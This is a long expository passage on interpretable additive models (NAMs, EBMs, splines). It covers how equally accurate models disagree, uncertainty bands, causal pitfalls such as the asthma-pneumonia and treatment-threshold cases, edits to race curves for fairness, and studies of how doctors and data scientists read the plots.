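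Since nobody knows the generator of a real dataset, Chang and colleagues also looked at each method's worst case. For every generated dataset, they gave the method with the most accurate curves 100 points and the least accurate 0, then kept each method's lowest score over the five generators. These lowest scores averaged 54 for FLAM, 52 for XGBoost, 38 for EBMs, 35 for splines, 23 for the best-first EBM and 20 for logistic regression. All are far below 100, so no method is a safe default. Predictive accuracy was the least reliable guide to curve accuracy for splines, which could rank well on AUC while their curves ranked poorly.

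Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models overall, partly because these detect sudden changes that smoother methods miss. They acknowledge leaving out the small datasets common in spline research, where a preference for smoothness might make up for the lack of data.

A NAM's inductive bias depends on details as small as the type of hidden unit. On intensive-care data, Agarwal and colleagues obtained jagged curves with ExU units and smoother ones with standard units, but the AUC was about 0.829 in both cases. Averaging an ensemble raised it only to about 0.830. A doctor who sees a sharp drop in one of these plots can't tell from the accuracy whether it reflects a pattern in the patient data or the choice of hidden unit.

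### A different feature with almost the same accuracy

Models in the Rashomon set can also disagree about which features matter. The simulation by Kovács, where $X_3$ can replace $X_5$, is simple enough to calculate how close such a contest is. The feature $X_3$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and

$$X_5 = X_3^2 + e_5,$$

where $e_5$ is noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The feature $X_5$ contributes $X_5^3$ to the outcome, which has noise of its own with a standard deviation of 0.5.

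If a model uses $X_3$ instead of $X_5$, the curve $x_3^6$ can stand in for $x_5^3$, with an error of

$$X_5^3 - X_3^6 \approx 3X_3^4\,e_5.$$

The mean square of this error is $9 \cdot \mathbb{E}[X_3^8] \cdot 0.05^2 = 9 \cdot \tfrac19 \cdot 0.0025 = 0.0025$. The noise in the outcome already contributes 0.25, so using the wrong feature raises the mean squared error by only 1 percent. The best possible RMSE rises from 0.500 to 0.5025.

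Zhang and colleagues' NAMs had RMSEs of 0.528 and 0.539, so imperfect training probably raised both errors more than the choice of feature did. Even with perfectly learned curves, an analyst would need about 1,600 test cases to detect the difference, as in the example of the two slopes.

The noise $e_5$ keeps the concurvity from being exact. It gives $X_5$ a little information that $X_3$ lacks, so a large enough dataset would favour the correct set.

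### Do well-trained models agree?

The best counterevidence to these results comes from Di Cecco, who overlaid the curves that four unrelated fitting procedures produced for California Housing and found that they agreed wherever data were dense. He also tried a fifth procedure, and he calls the best additive model of this dataset "a single solution reached from five directions". He attributes disagreement in dense regions to unfinished training.

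That diagnosis fits the best-first EBM. Chang and colleagues stopped training their EBMs when the error on separate validation data no longer improved, and any feature without a tree by then has a flat curve. More rounds would probably have moved the race curve away from zero, but the model would also have started to fit noise, which the researchers stopped early to avoid. Training for longer therefore isn't always a usable remedy.

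The diagnosis doesn't fit splines and FLAM. For a given penalty, each has a best solution that standard software can find. Their curves can still differ after training finishes, because splines penalise bends and FLAM penalises steps. The curves should become more similar as the data grow and the penalties matter less. California Housing is a favourable case for this, with 20,433 districts, eight features and a fairly predictable outcome. COMPAS has under a third as many cases and a much noisier outcome.

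Di Cecco compared accuracy on nine datasets but overlaid the curves for only this one. Even in this dataset, average rooms and average bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, and he concedes that the methods agree on such features partly because they all favor smooth functions. The overlay shows that different methods can agree when data are plentiful, but not that they would agree on a few thousand noisy cases.

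### Exploring the set of good models

If many models are equally good, an analyst can study the whole set instead of choosing one model. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing every model in the set is generally intractable. Researchers therefore often sample the set or search it for a model with a desired property.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, found a convenient description for one type of additive model. They divide each feature into bins, so every curve is a step function and a vector $\omega$ of step heights describes the whole model. The loss $L$ combines the prediction error with penalties on the size and number of the steps. Near the best model $\omega^*$, the set of models with a loss of at most $\theta$ is approximately

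$$\tfrac12 (\omega - \omega^*)^\top H\,(\omega - \omega^*) \le \theta - L(\omega^*),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This is an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of the ellipse for the two slopes, and it is long in the directions in which curves can trade effects. Zhong and colleagues start from this approximation and then adjust the ellipsoid until it fills as much of the true set as possible. In most of their examples, $\theta$ is 1 percent above the lowest loss.

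The ellipsoid makes it quick to check what the good models have in common. On a dataset for diagnosing diabetes, glucose was the most important feature in every good model. The curve for blood pressure had a jump at about 60, which a user might suspect was an artefact. Within 0.04 seconds, the method found an equally good model in which the curve only falls. Two other requests specified exactly how to flatten the jump, but the resulting models were outside the set of good models, and the closest good models kept a small step. Users can therefore choose between curves, and they can also see when the data don't support a change.

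Zhong and colleagues also used the set to examine a curve for a measure of blood oxygen in intensive-care patients, which had a deep dip at a value of about 330. They drew 10,000 models at random from the ellipsoid. The curve jumped down at that point in 7,012 of them and jumped up in some of the others. The bin at that point contained only 0.012 percent of the cases, so its height hardly affected the loss.

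The 70 percent is the share of sampled models that have the dip, not the probability that the dip is real. The models are sampled uniformly from the ellipsoid's volume, and most of the volume of a high-dimensional ellipsoid lies near its surface. With 30 step heights, for instance, 96 percent of the sampled models would use more than four-fifths of the permitted extra loss. The count shows that good models exist both with and without the dip, but it isn't weighted by how well each model fits the data.

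The set also depends on choices the analyst makes beforehand. It contains only step functions with particular bins and penalties, so it leaves out smooth curves and neural networks. Zhong and colleagues can merge bins to explore simpler models, but they concede that people may struggle to take in so many combinations. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) extends the idea across several classes of model and their training settings, which covers a wider range of models but adds to the number of combinations people have to take in.

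### Ranges of importance

Fisher and colleagues condense the set to a range for each feature. They measure how much a model relies on a feature by giving each case the feature's value from another, randomly chosen case:

$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss after exchanging the feature's values}}{\text{expected loss with the original values}}.$$

A model with a reliance of 1 has the same loss without the feature, and a model with a reliance of 2 has twice the loss. The range runs from the lowest to the highest reliance among models in the Rashomon set.

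In the example of the two slopes, the true model has a reliance of 3 on $X_1$. The model with slopes of 1.7 and 0.3 has a reliance of 6.7, and the one with slopes of 0.3 and 1.7 has a reliance of 1.2. All three are within 1 percent of the lowest error, so someone who looked at only one of them could conclude that $X_1$ is either dominant or nearly irrelevant. Reporting the range, from about 1.2 to 6.7, shows this uncertainty.

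A range can also help outsiders study a company's model that they cannot inspect. Fisher and colleagues fitted a flexible class of models to the COMPAS scores and computed how much any good model could rely on race, sex and their possible proxies. They concluded that these are probably not the main factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in their class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

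However, separate ranges don't show how a model's reliance on one feature is related to its reliance on another. The features $X_1$ and $X_2$ have the same wide range, but whenever a good model's reliance on one is low, its reliance on the other is high, so it cannot ignore both. The ranges are also hard to compute for neural networks. Finding the ends of a range is at least as hard as finding the best network, and Fisher and colleagues call it an open problem.

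### What a band around a curve covers

NAM plots often show a band around each curve, or a bundle of curves from an ensemble. Such bands look alike but represent different kinds of uncertainty.

An ensemble of NAMs with different random starting weights shows how much the curves vary for one design, one dataset and one set of training options. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the good models from such repeated runs an empirical Rashomon set, and stresses that it contains only models that the chosen training procedures can reach. For example, the NAMs with ExUs and those with standard units have the same AUC but different curves, and an ensemble of only one kind would not reveal this. Varying the training options only partly solves the problem. In a small regression example in *CASHomon Sets*, changing the strength and type of the penalty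 reached only part of the Rashomon set.

Training each member on a resampled version of the data adds uncertainty from the limited sample, but it still tends to understate how different good models can be. When Zhong and colleagues tried to reconstruct the Rashomon set from logistic regressions and EBMs trained on resampled data, the models were often too similar, since each run optimizes the fit to its sample and not the difference from other good models. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) adds that resampling lowers the quality of the individual models, whereas every model in the Rashomon set has the support of the full training data.

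*Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical alternative to resampling for estimating how much an EBM's curves would change if the model were retrained on a new dataset. The method averages the trees during boosting instead of adding them up. The averaged model converges to a form of regression whose known statistical properties yield a confidence interval for each curve. The calculation takes all the features into account together. The intervals narrow slowly, in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the sample size, so halving their width takes eight times as much data.

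The guarantee assumes that the true function is additive, that none of its curves is infinitely steep, and that the density of feature combinations stays between two positive bounds. The second condition rules out jumps, and the third, if it applies to the whole box of feature values, rules out exact concurvity. Under these favourable conditions, the intervals cover sampling variation, but not how the curves would differ if splines or a NAM were fitted to the same data.

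### Bayesian bands and correlated features

In *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023) give NAM curves uncertainty bands without using an ensemble. After training, they measure how sharply the loss rises as the weights move from their trained values. Where the loss rises slowly, many weights are plausible and the band is wide. On MIMIC-III, their model had an AUC of 0.796, against 0.776 for an ordinary NAM, and its curves were smoother.

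The paper treats the networks for different features as independent to keep the calculation manageable. Its appendix explains this choice with an example. If two numbers must add up to 20, each is very uncertain on its own, because an increase in one can offset a decrease in the other. Similarly, without the independence assumption, every curve's uncertainty band would widen merely because constants can move between curves, which centring makes irrelevant.

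The assumption removes not only the constants but also some of the uncertainty about the slopes. With 100 cases and two features whose correlation is 0.99, the standard error of each slope was about 0.71. A method that holds the other slope fixed reports about 0.10, because it ignores the possibility that both slopes are wrong in opposite directions. Its band is therefore seven times too narrow when the features are strongly correlated, which is when a reader most needs a warning.

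The MIMIC-III results include a real example. Bicarbonate and the anion gap, two related blood measurements, carry much of the same information about risk. The model kept the anion gap and gave bicarbonate a flat curve. A figure caption describes bicarbonate as uninformative, but according to the text it is redundant. A doctor who saw only the plot could conclude that bicarbonate has nothing to do with mortality.

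Bouchiat and colleagues do calculate how the networks depend on one another in a later step, and they treat strong dependence between two networks as a sign that the features may interact. Concurvity also produces strong dependence. In the two-slope example, the estimates have a correlation of $-0.99$ although the outcome contains no interaction. Readers could therefore also use this calculation to identify pairs of curves they shouldn't interpret separately.

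### Importance for groups of features

When the data determine a sum better than its parts, it makes sense to report the sum. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features*, define the importance of a group $G$ as the average size of its combined contribution:

$$I_G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big|\sum_{k \in G} f_k(x_{j,k})\Big|.$$

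The analyst can choose the feature groups after training, and the groups may overlap. For the models with slopes $(1.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 1.7)$, the importance of $X_1$ alone is 1.36 in the first and 0.24 in the second, but the importance of the pair is 1.59 in both.

Bosschieter and colleagues tested the measure on EBMs with artificial data. When they duplicated a feature, the EBM split the effect equally between the copies, so each looked half as important as the original, although the pair kept the full importance. A ranking of single features could therefore place a strong signal too low just because the dataset records it several times.

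The measure can also understate the importance of a group of features. In another test, the outcome was 1 whenever $x$ exceeded $z$, and $z$ equaled $x$ plus a small random amount. The pair completely determined the outcome, but the two curves had opposite slopes and nearly cancelled in most cases, so the pair had a lower importance than either feature alone. A low value for a group can mean that its features don't matter or that the outcome depends on a small difference between them.

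Group importance is stable only if the group includes all the features that can replace one another. In the simulation by Kovács, a group of $X_3$ and $X_5$ would keep about the same importance whichever of the two the model used, but a group of $X_5$ and $X_1$ would not. So the analyst needs to know which features overlap before choosing the groups. The measure also reduces several curves to one number, so a reader can't tell from it whether the risk rises or falls, or where.

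## From a curve to a claim about the world

A curve can mislead someone who wants to know what would happen if a feature changed, even if the data determine the curves, there are no interactions and the model has estimated everything well.

Let $X_1$ be the dose of a drug, $X_2$ its concentration in the blood and $Y$ its effect on the patient:

$$X_2 = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X_2.$$

The noise stands for differences in how well patients absorb the drug. It also keeps the features from being copies of each other, so only one set of centred curves predicts $Y$ perfectly. The curve for concentration is a straight line with a slope of 1, and the curve for dose is flat. Yet if doctors raise every dose by one unit, the effect rises by one unit.

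The dose works through the concentration, which makes concentration a mediator. The flat curve describes patients with equal concentrations, and among them the dose makes no difference, because those who took more absorbed less of it. Without the concentration column, the dose curve would have a slope of 1, but the model would predict less accurately. An analyst who selects features by accuracy would therefore keep the concentration and drop the dose, even though the dose is what a doctor can set directly.

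### Holding the other features fixed

Anyone can change one input to a model and leave the others alone, but changing a patient's dose also changes whatever depends on the dose. The direct effect is the effect of the dose with the mediators held fixed, and the total effect is its effect when the mediators are allowed to change. In the drug example, the direct effect of a unit of dose is 0 and the total effect is 1.

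A partial dependence plot, a common way of plotting any model, sets one feature to the same value $x$ for every case and averages the predictions. For an additive model with centred curves, on the scale of the sum, this gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\beta + f_k(x) + \sum_{j \neq k} f_j(x_{i,j})\Big) = \beta + f_k(x),$$

which is the feature's own curve shifted by a constant. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show direct effects on the model's output, and proposes a separate plot for total effects, in which the other features respond as a causal model specifies. The analyst has to supply that causal model.

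For the curve to also show the effect of changing the feature in the world, the other features must satisfy the back-door criterion, according to a result by Zhao and Hastie cited in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024). Roughly, none of the other features may be a consequence of the feature, and together they must account for every common cause of the feature and the outcome. The concentration violates the first condition because it is a consequence of the dose. The model without age in the earlier flu example violated the second.

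Nobody can check these conditions from the data alone. Let the dose and the noise in the drug example be normal with variance 1. Now imagine a different situation, in which $X_2$ is the severity of an illness, $Y$ is again equal to $X_2$, and $X_1$ is a symptom with

$$X_1 = \tfrac12 X_2 + \text{noise}.$$

If severity has variance 2 and this noise has variance ½, the data have the same distribution as before, so the fitted curves are identical. But relieving the symptom does not change $Y$, whereas raising the dose did.

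A single model may also be unable to show the total effect of every feature. Suppose the drug acts directly as well as through the blood, so that $Y = X_1 + X_2$. Raising the dose by one unit now raises $Y$ by 2, and raising only the concentration by one unit raises it by 1.

| Features in the model | Slope for dose | Slope for concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Dose and concentration | 1 | 1 |
| Dose only | 2 | – |
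| Concentration only | – | 1.5 |

An analyst has to leave the concentration out of the model to estimate the effect of the dose correctly, but has to include the dose when estimating the effect of the concentration. The curves of one model usually appear side by side in the same format, although they may need different causal interpretations.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that NAMs, like all GAMs, "are not causal models", and that the plots don't show what would happen if doctors lowered a patient's fever or blood pressure.

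### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate method that produced readable rules learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than in the general population.

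The researchers decided against the networks and used logistic regression. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as retraining it without that feature, but they worried because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten pair terms on data from 14,199 of the patients. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports that the odds of death were 20 percent lower with asthma, 18 percent lower with chronic lung disease and over 30 percent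 lower with a history of chest pain.

Suppose that 9 percent of asthma patients die with intensive care, 25 percent would die at home, and 11 percent of other patients die with ordinary care. A model trained on hospital records would predict a lower risk for asthma patients (9 percent) than for other patients (11 percent). If a hospital used these predictions to send low-risk patients home, the asthma patients' risk would rise to 25 percent, because care mediates the effect of asthma on death and using the model changes the care.

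Whether the curve needs correcting depends on its use. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for actuarial purposes but says it needs repair before anyone bases treatment on it. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care that patients actually receive, and under that care asthma is associated with a lower risk. Adding treatment as a feature might not have solved the hospital's problem. If nearly every asthma patient went to intensive care, the data contain hardly any who didn't, which makes it hard to estimate their risk without it.

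### Missing values and treatment thresholds

A different kind of dip appears in models of deaths in intensive care. One feature is an oxygen ratio, which measures how well oxygen passes from the air into the blood. In the NAM by Agarwal and colleagues, the risk drops suddenly at a ratio of 332. Most patients had no measurement, often because doctors considered them healthy in this respect, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, which was 332. At that point the curve mainly describes people whom nobody had tested. A patient with a measured ratio of 332 gets the low risk of a group to which they don't belong. (The dip near 330 that Zhong and colleagues studied lay in a bin with almost no cases, so the same explanation can't simply carry over to it.)

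Agarwal and colleagues suggest recognising such cases by a jump that sits exactly at the feature's average and moves the predicted risk towards that of healthy patients. This only works if the model can represent the jump. Chang and colleagues found the drop in the curves of EBMs and FLAM, but splines were too smooth to show it. The spline curve was instead distorted between about 300 and 600, so it understated the risk of patients in that range.

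The pneumonia data use another code for missing values. For 91 percent of patients the recorded heart rate is 0, which means nobody measured it or staff assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues discovered this only because the curve looked odd, and they concede it isn't clear what the model should predict in that range.

The dips in risk near systolic pressures of 175, 200 and 225 in the intensive-care data are harder to explain. Agarwal et al. and Chang et al. interpret these values as thresholds at which doctors begin more aggressive treatment. This mechanism is plausible. Suppose that untreated risk is 5 percent at a pressure of 170 and rises by one percentage point for every 10 units, while treated risk is 5 percent at any pressure. If doctors treat everyone from 200 upwards, the observed risk rises to almost 8 percent just below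 200, then drops to 5 percent at 200. The drop is caused by the treatment, which would also have helped patients between 170 and 200, and not by any benefit of higher pressure.

Lengerich and colleagues (2025) simulated eight versions of this mechanism, combining four kinds of treatment benefit with strict or loose adherence to the threshold. Strict adherence can produce sudden jumps in risk, which loose adherence turns into a rise followed by a fall. The simulations show that thresholds can create these shapes, but other causes may too. The evidence for the threshold explanation is weak for blood pressure. Both groups qualify it with "probably" or "likely", and tree-based methods learned changes at 175 and 225 even from artificial data with a smooth curve.

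For two blood tests, Lengerich and colleagues could compare the curves with recorded treatments. In all three versions of a hospital database that spans decades, the risk of death falls once sodium exceeds 150 milliequivalents per litre. Patients above that level also receive more water and electrolytes. For creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, the risk in the newest data is highest between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre and then falls, while the use of continuous dialysis rises sharply at 3 and again at 6. These treatment patterns are much better evidence that treatment lowers the risk than a dip at a round number alone, but they are still associations, and the researchers say prospective studies would have to establish the cause.

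### What the plots revealed and what they left open

These cases are a strong argument for additive models. Ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't have exposed the patterns, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients and had the same filled-in values, so a model that used the patterns would score better. Someone could have probed a neural network for the effect of asthma, but only after suspecting it. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana recalled that the networks of the 1990s had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk. The researchers didn't notice this until they saw the additive model, because the rule-based method had no rules about either condition.

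The plots didn't supply the explanations, however. The intensive-care NAM also predicts a lower risk for patients with AIDS. Agarwal and colleagues asked doctors, who thought this was probably correct because AIDS is a relatively treatable reason for being in intensive care, and a patient admitted for it probably doesn't have one of the more dangerous conditions. The pattern holds among people in intensive care and doesn't mean that AIDS protects anyone.

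| Surprising fall in risk | Proposed explanation | Basis for the explanation | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, among pneumonia patients | Immediate intensive care | Knowledge of hospital practice | Change the curve before using it for admissions |
| AIDS, in intensive care | Other reasons for admission are more dangerous | Doctors' judgment | Keep the curve for predictions in intensive care |
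| Oxygen ratio of 332 | Missing values replaced by the average | Inspection of the data | Code missing values separately |
| Blood pressure near 175, 200 and 225 | Treatment begins at these levels | Knowledge of treatment thresholds | Check treatment records |

A plot shows only where the curve is lower than expected, and often several explanations remain possible. Caruana and colleagues suggest overfitting as an explanation for the drop in pneumonia risk above age 100, but also mention that people who live that long may have unusual genes. They suggest retirement and changes in health insurance as explanations for a jump at age 67.

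Readers also look for an explanation only when a curve surprises them. Suppose that without intensive care, asthma triples the odds of death, and that treatment had reduced the odds ratio to 1.2 instead of 0.8. The asthma curve would then rise by 0.18 in log-odds, compared with 1.10 without treatment. A doctor would probably accept the curve because it rises as expected, even though it would show only a sixth of the increase in log-odds that these patients would face if sent home.

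### Removing the race curve

People can delete a curve if it shows an effect they don't want the model to use. Agarwal and colleagues trained a NAM on ProPublica's COMPAS data to predict reoffending, and its race curve was higher for Black defendants than for white or Asian ones. They propose setting this curve to zero after training. Because the curve is centred, this doesn't change the average of the sum of the curves, though the average probability may shift a little. They expect the AUC to fall but think the model may be fairer for bail decisions.

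Agarwal and colleagues advise against deleting the race column before training because the bias is then likely to spread to correlated features, where it is harder to find. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

Suppose there are two features, group membership and prior arrest. Groups A and B are equally large, and 20 percent of A and 80 percent of B have a prior arrest. The outcome is a risk score with one point for a prior arrest and one point for belonging to group B.

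| Model | Step for a prior arrest | Step for group B | Average score, B minus A | Same arrest record, B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with both features | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Group deleted before training | 1.6 | – | 0.96 | 0 |
| Group curve set to zero after training | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Group curve set to zero, arrests measured from each group's average | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

If the analyst deletes the group column before training, the step for a prior arrest grows from 1 to 1.6. Group B includes 80 percent of people with a prior arrest but only 20 percent of people without one, so the arrest feature absorbs 0.6 of the group effect. Deleting the group's curve after training keeps the step at 1 and leaves a smaller gap between the groups.

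The idea isn't specific to NAMs. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) demonstrates it with a linear regression for salaries and concludes that organisations need to collect sensitive data to prevent discrimination. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2018) turns it into a general procedure that includes the sensitive feature in training and masks it at prediction. This improved fairness on several real datasets with very little loss of accuracy.

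But a gap of 0.6 remains in the example, because group B has more prior arrests. If police patrol B's neighbourhoods more heavily and record more arrests for the same behaviour, this gap also results from unequal treatment, and the edit doesn't remove it. When a protected feature is removed, the remaining features can still carry nearly all the information about it. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) found that deleting gender from the Adult census data before training left both the accuracy and the disparity between men and women almost unchanged.

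A stronger method removes the information about race from all the other features. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017) reports that this eliminated racial disparities from predictions of re-arrest with minimal loss of accuracy. The last row of the table shows a simple version, which subtracts each group's average from the arrest feature. This closes the gap between the groups' average scores, but a person from group A now scores 0.6 higher than someone from the other group with the same record. The model's curves can't show whether a fair decision requires equal averages or equal scores for equal records.

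The result of deleting the race curve also depends on whether training put the effect of race there. If everybody in B and nobody in A had a prior arrest, training could divide the effect arbitrarily between the race and prior-arrest curves, as in the stroke example, and the gap after the edit could be 2, 1 or 0. The best-first EBM's race curve on COMPAS was already flat, so deleting it would change almost nothing, and correlated features might still carry the effect.

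A single race curve may not fit both men and women. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a NAM with separate outputs for men and women, the race curves differed: compared with men of the same group, predicted risk was lower for Black women and higher for white and Hispanic women. Men make up 81 percent of the data, so a single curve mostly describes them, and deleting it corrects women's scores by roughly the amount estimated for men.

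In the heart-attack model by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, access to the curves made the gap in detection rates between the sexes easier to trace but didn't lead to a better correction. Deleting the terms for sex left a gap of 4.3 percentage points. Editing the curves and also equalising the intercepts, which in effect gives each sex its own threshold, reduced it to 1.0. Explicit thresholds for each sex reduced it to 1.25, and reweighting the training data reduced it to 0.9. These differences between methods are well within the variation between runs. The last two methods also work for black boxes, and with XGBoost they left gaps of 1.1 and 1.2.

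### Doctors and analysts as editors

Wang, Kale and colleagues built GAM Changer (*Interpretability, Then What?*, 2022), a tool that lets people flatten, smooth or redraw the curves of an additive model. A physician on their team used it on a model trained on data from 26,564 children to predict treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician removed a peak in risk at a body temperature of 96°F, which had no physiological explanation, and flattened a dip between 103 and 104°F that might have come from delayed treatment. For very low blood pressure, the physician raised the predicted risk even though many of the readings were probably errors, because a false alarm is safer than a missed case. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit differently where false alarms do more harm, as in prostate cancer screening. An edited curve can therefore reflect a judgment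 about which prediction errors are worse, as well as a correction of the data.

The team also edited the pneumonia model by setting the asthma curve to zero. They call this conservative, and it improves admission decisions. But zero means average risk, and Caruana and colleagues say that asthma patients have a much higher risk if they aren't in hospital. The data don't show how high the curve should be. The edit also has the same weakness as deleting the race curve, because a patient with asthma may also have chronic lung disease on record, and that curve still lowers the predicted risk.

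GAM Changer shows how each edit affects accuracy. When the team raised the risk for patients over 100 to that of slightly younger ones, overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, and the model misclassified two more of the 28 patients affected, who were disproportionately women. These figures help catch side effects, but they can't show whether an edit is right. The validation patients had received the usual care, so correcting the asthma curve should make the model less accurate on them.

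Seven data scientists who tried the tool on a loan model disagreed about what to change. The predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debt went from 0 to 3 percent of income. Five of them found this sensible, since people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five still removed the rise, one to make the curve go in a single direction and the other to avoid penalizing people for having no debt. Another participant kept it, and another wouldn't change it without asking finance experts. One participant also worried that anyone could now add "whatever relationship they want". The group was small, and all were volunteers who already used additive models at work.

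*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed record of doctors inspecting a model. The model was an EBM trained on 15,589 intensive care stays at a German hospital to predict which patients would return or die within three days of leaving. Two senior physicians and the model's developer reviewed all 80 curves and five heat maps in four hours, about three minutes for each. They found problems in 33 and removed 18, including every heat map. They removed ten because they couldn't interpret them, six because they contradicted medical knowledge and six because they contained artefacts of the data, some for more than one reason. Five of the artefacts concerned a blood-clotting test that the hospital had measured differently since 2019, a problem nobody had raised before.

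The removals did little harm to accuracy. The final model had an AUC of 0.680, up from 0.646 before the inspection, which Hegselmann and colleagues take as a sign of better generalisation. But the 80 curves without the heat maps had already reached 0.681, so the improvement came from dropping the heat maps. The area under the precision-recall curve, a second measure, was 0.130 for the 80 curves and 0.119 for the final 67, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

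The team found it hard to decide which functions to remove, since most had a questionable stretch, and the researchers expect that other doctors would have removed different ones. They also observed that team members tended to come up with explanations for curves without clear evidence. When a function was harder to interpret, the team found it harder to justify removing it and was more inclined to trust that the algorithm had found something real.

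## What people make of the plots

Someone who can read a value off a curve in a plot of an additive model may still struggle to add up several contributions, notice an implausible curve, know when to distrust one, or make a better decision, because these tasks take different skills. In experiments, people have done well at reading values and much worse at the other tasks.

### Reading a single curve

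Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020, *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*) showed twelve doctors in Münster a ten-minute introductory video and eight plots, four curves and four heat maps. The plots came from a tree-based additive model that predicts deaths in intensive care and includes terms for pairs of features. When the doctors had to read off the risk for a given value, or a value for a given risk, 91 percent of their answers were correct. Most of the mistakes were rounding errors or came from reading the neighbouring step.

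The doctors also judged 30 yes/no statements about the plots, such as whether the risk is lower at 35 breaths per minute than at 30. They answered 83 percent correctly. A doctor who knew about two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would score the same, since guessing alone would give 50 percent. Specialists scored 89 percent and residents 78 percent. When asked how confident they were, the doctors typically answered "certain". Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that doctors can interpret such models, but warn that they may overestimate how well they do so.

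The general public would probably do worse. For *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) recruited online workers to study plots of a house-price model. Only 398 of the 1,858 people who attempted the survey passed a screening test on reading charts.

People can also read the height of a curve correctly without knowing what it means. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots from an EBM, and the others saw SHAP plots for boosted trees. All had access to a tutorial. When asked to describe the score axis of the one-feature plots, 1.9 percent did so accurately and 7.5 percent did so partly accurately. Another 43 percent repeated the axis title. The remaining 48 percent didn't understand the axis, and many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the actual outcomes.

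These figures combine the results for EBM and SHAP readers. On four multiple-choice questions, the EBM readers were more accurate than the SHAP readers and reported less mental effort. Additive plots are therefore easier to read than those of SHAP, a popular post-hoc alternative, even if few readers could explain the axis.

### Using several plots together

In *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), Kaur, Conrad and colleagues gave 119 machine-learning practitioners a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 and asked them five multiple-choice questions. One question listed a person's feature values and asked what the model had predicted and why. A chart showed each feature's contribution, so the practitioners had to weigh the positive contributions against the negative ones. One of the wrong answers pointed to the large negative constant.

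Some participants received EBM or SHAP plots and others an interactive dashboard. A control group received an XGBoost model without ready-made plots.

| Group | Correct answers | Minutes | Mental effort (1 to 7) | Hints used (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made plots | 59.2% | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| EBM plots | 44.2% | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP plots | 42.4% | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Interactive dashboard, EBM | 40.9% | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
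| Interactive dashboard, SHAP | 41.7% | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

Two of the five options in each question counted as correct, so someone who picked at random would score 40 percent on average. The EBM readers scored 44.2 percent, which is within sampling error of chance for a group of 24. They may have understood more than the score suggests, because the researchers wrote some of the wrong options to attract people who glance at a chart or rely on common sense. But a reader who understood the effects should have rejected those options.

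The control group could also get plots. Its hints pointed to code and tools for making them, and the hint for the question about one person's prediction contained the chart itself. This group also read more documentation and wrote more code. So the experiment compares plots people receive with plots they have to work for. Kaur and colleagues attribute the difference to satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. Since the control group also had a different model, the plots may not account for the whole difference.

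### Noticing an implausible curve

Plots of intensive-care models revealed that missing oxygen ratios had been filled in. Before their survey, Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted a similar fault in census data. They replaced the ages of 10 percent of the high earners with the overall average of 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. They then asked eleven data scientists how age relates to income. Six used EBM plots and five used SHAP plots.

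Four of the eleven expressed some doubt. An EBM reader said of the spike: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

The data also recorded education twice, once as a category and once as a number, and three of the eleven participants noticed this. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding a problem. Their average confidence in understanding the plots was 5.6 out of 7.

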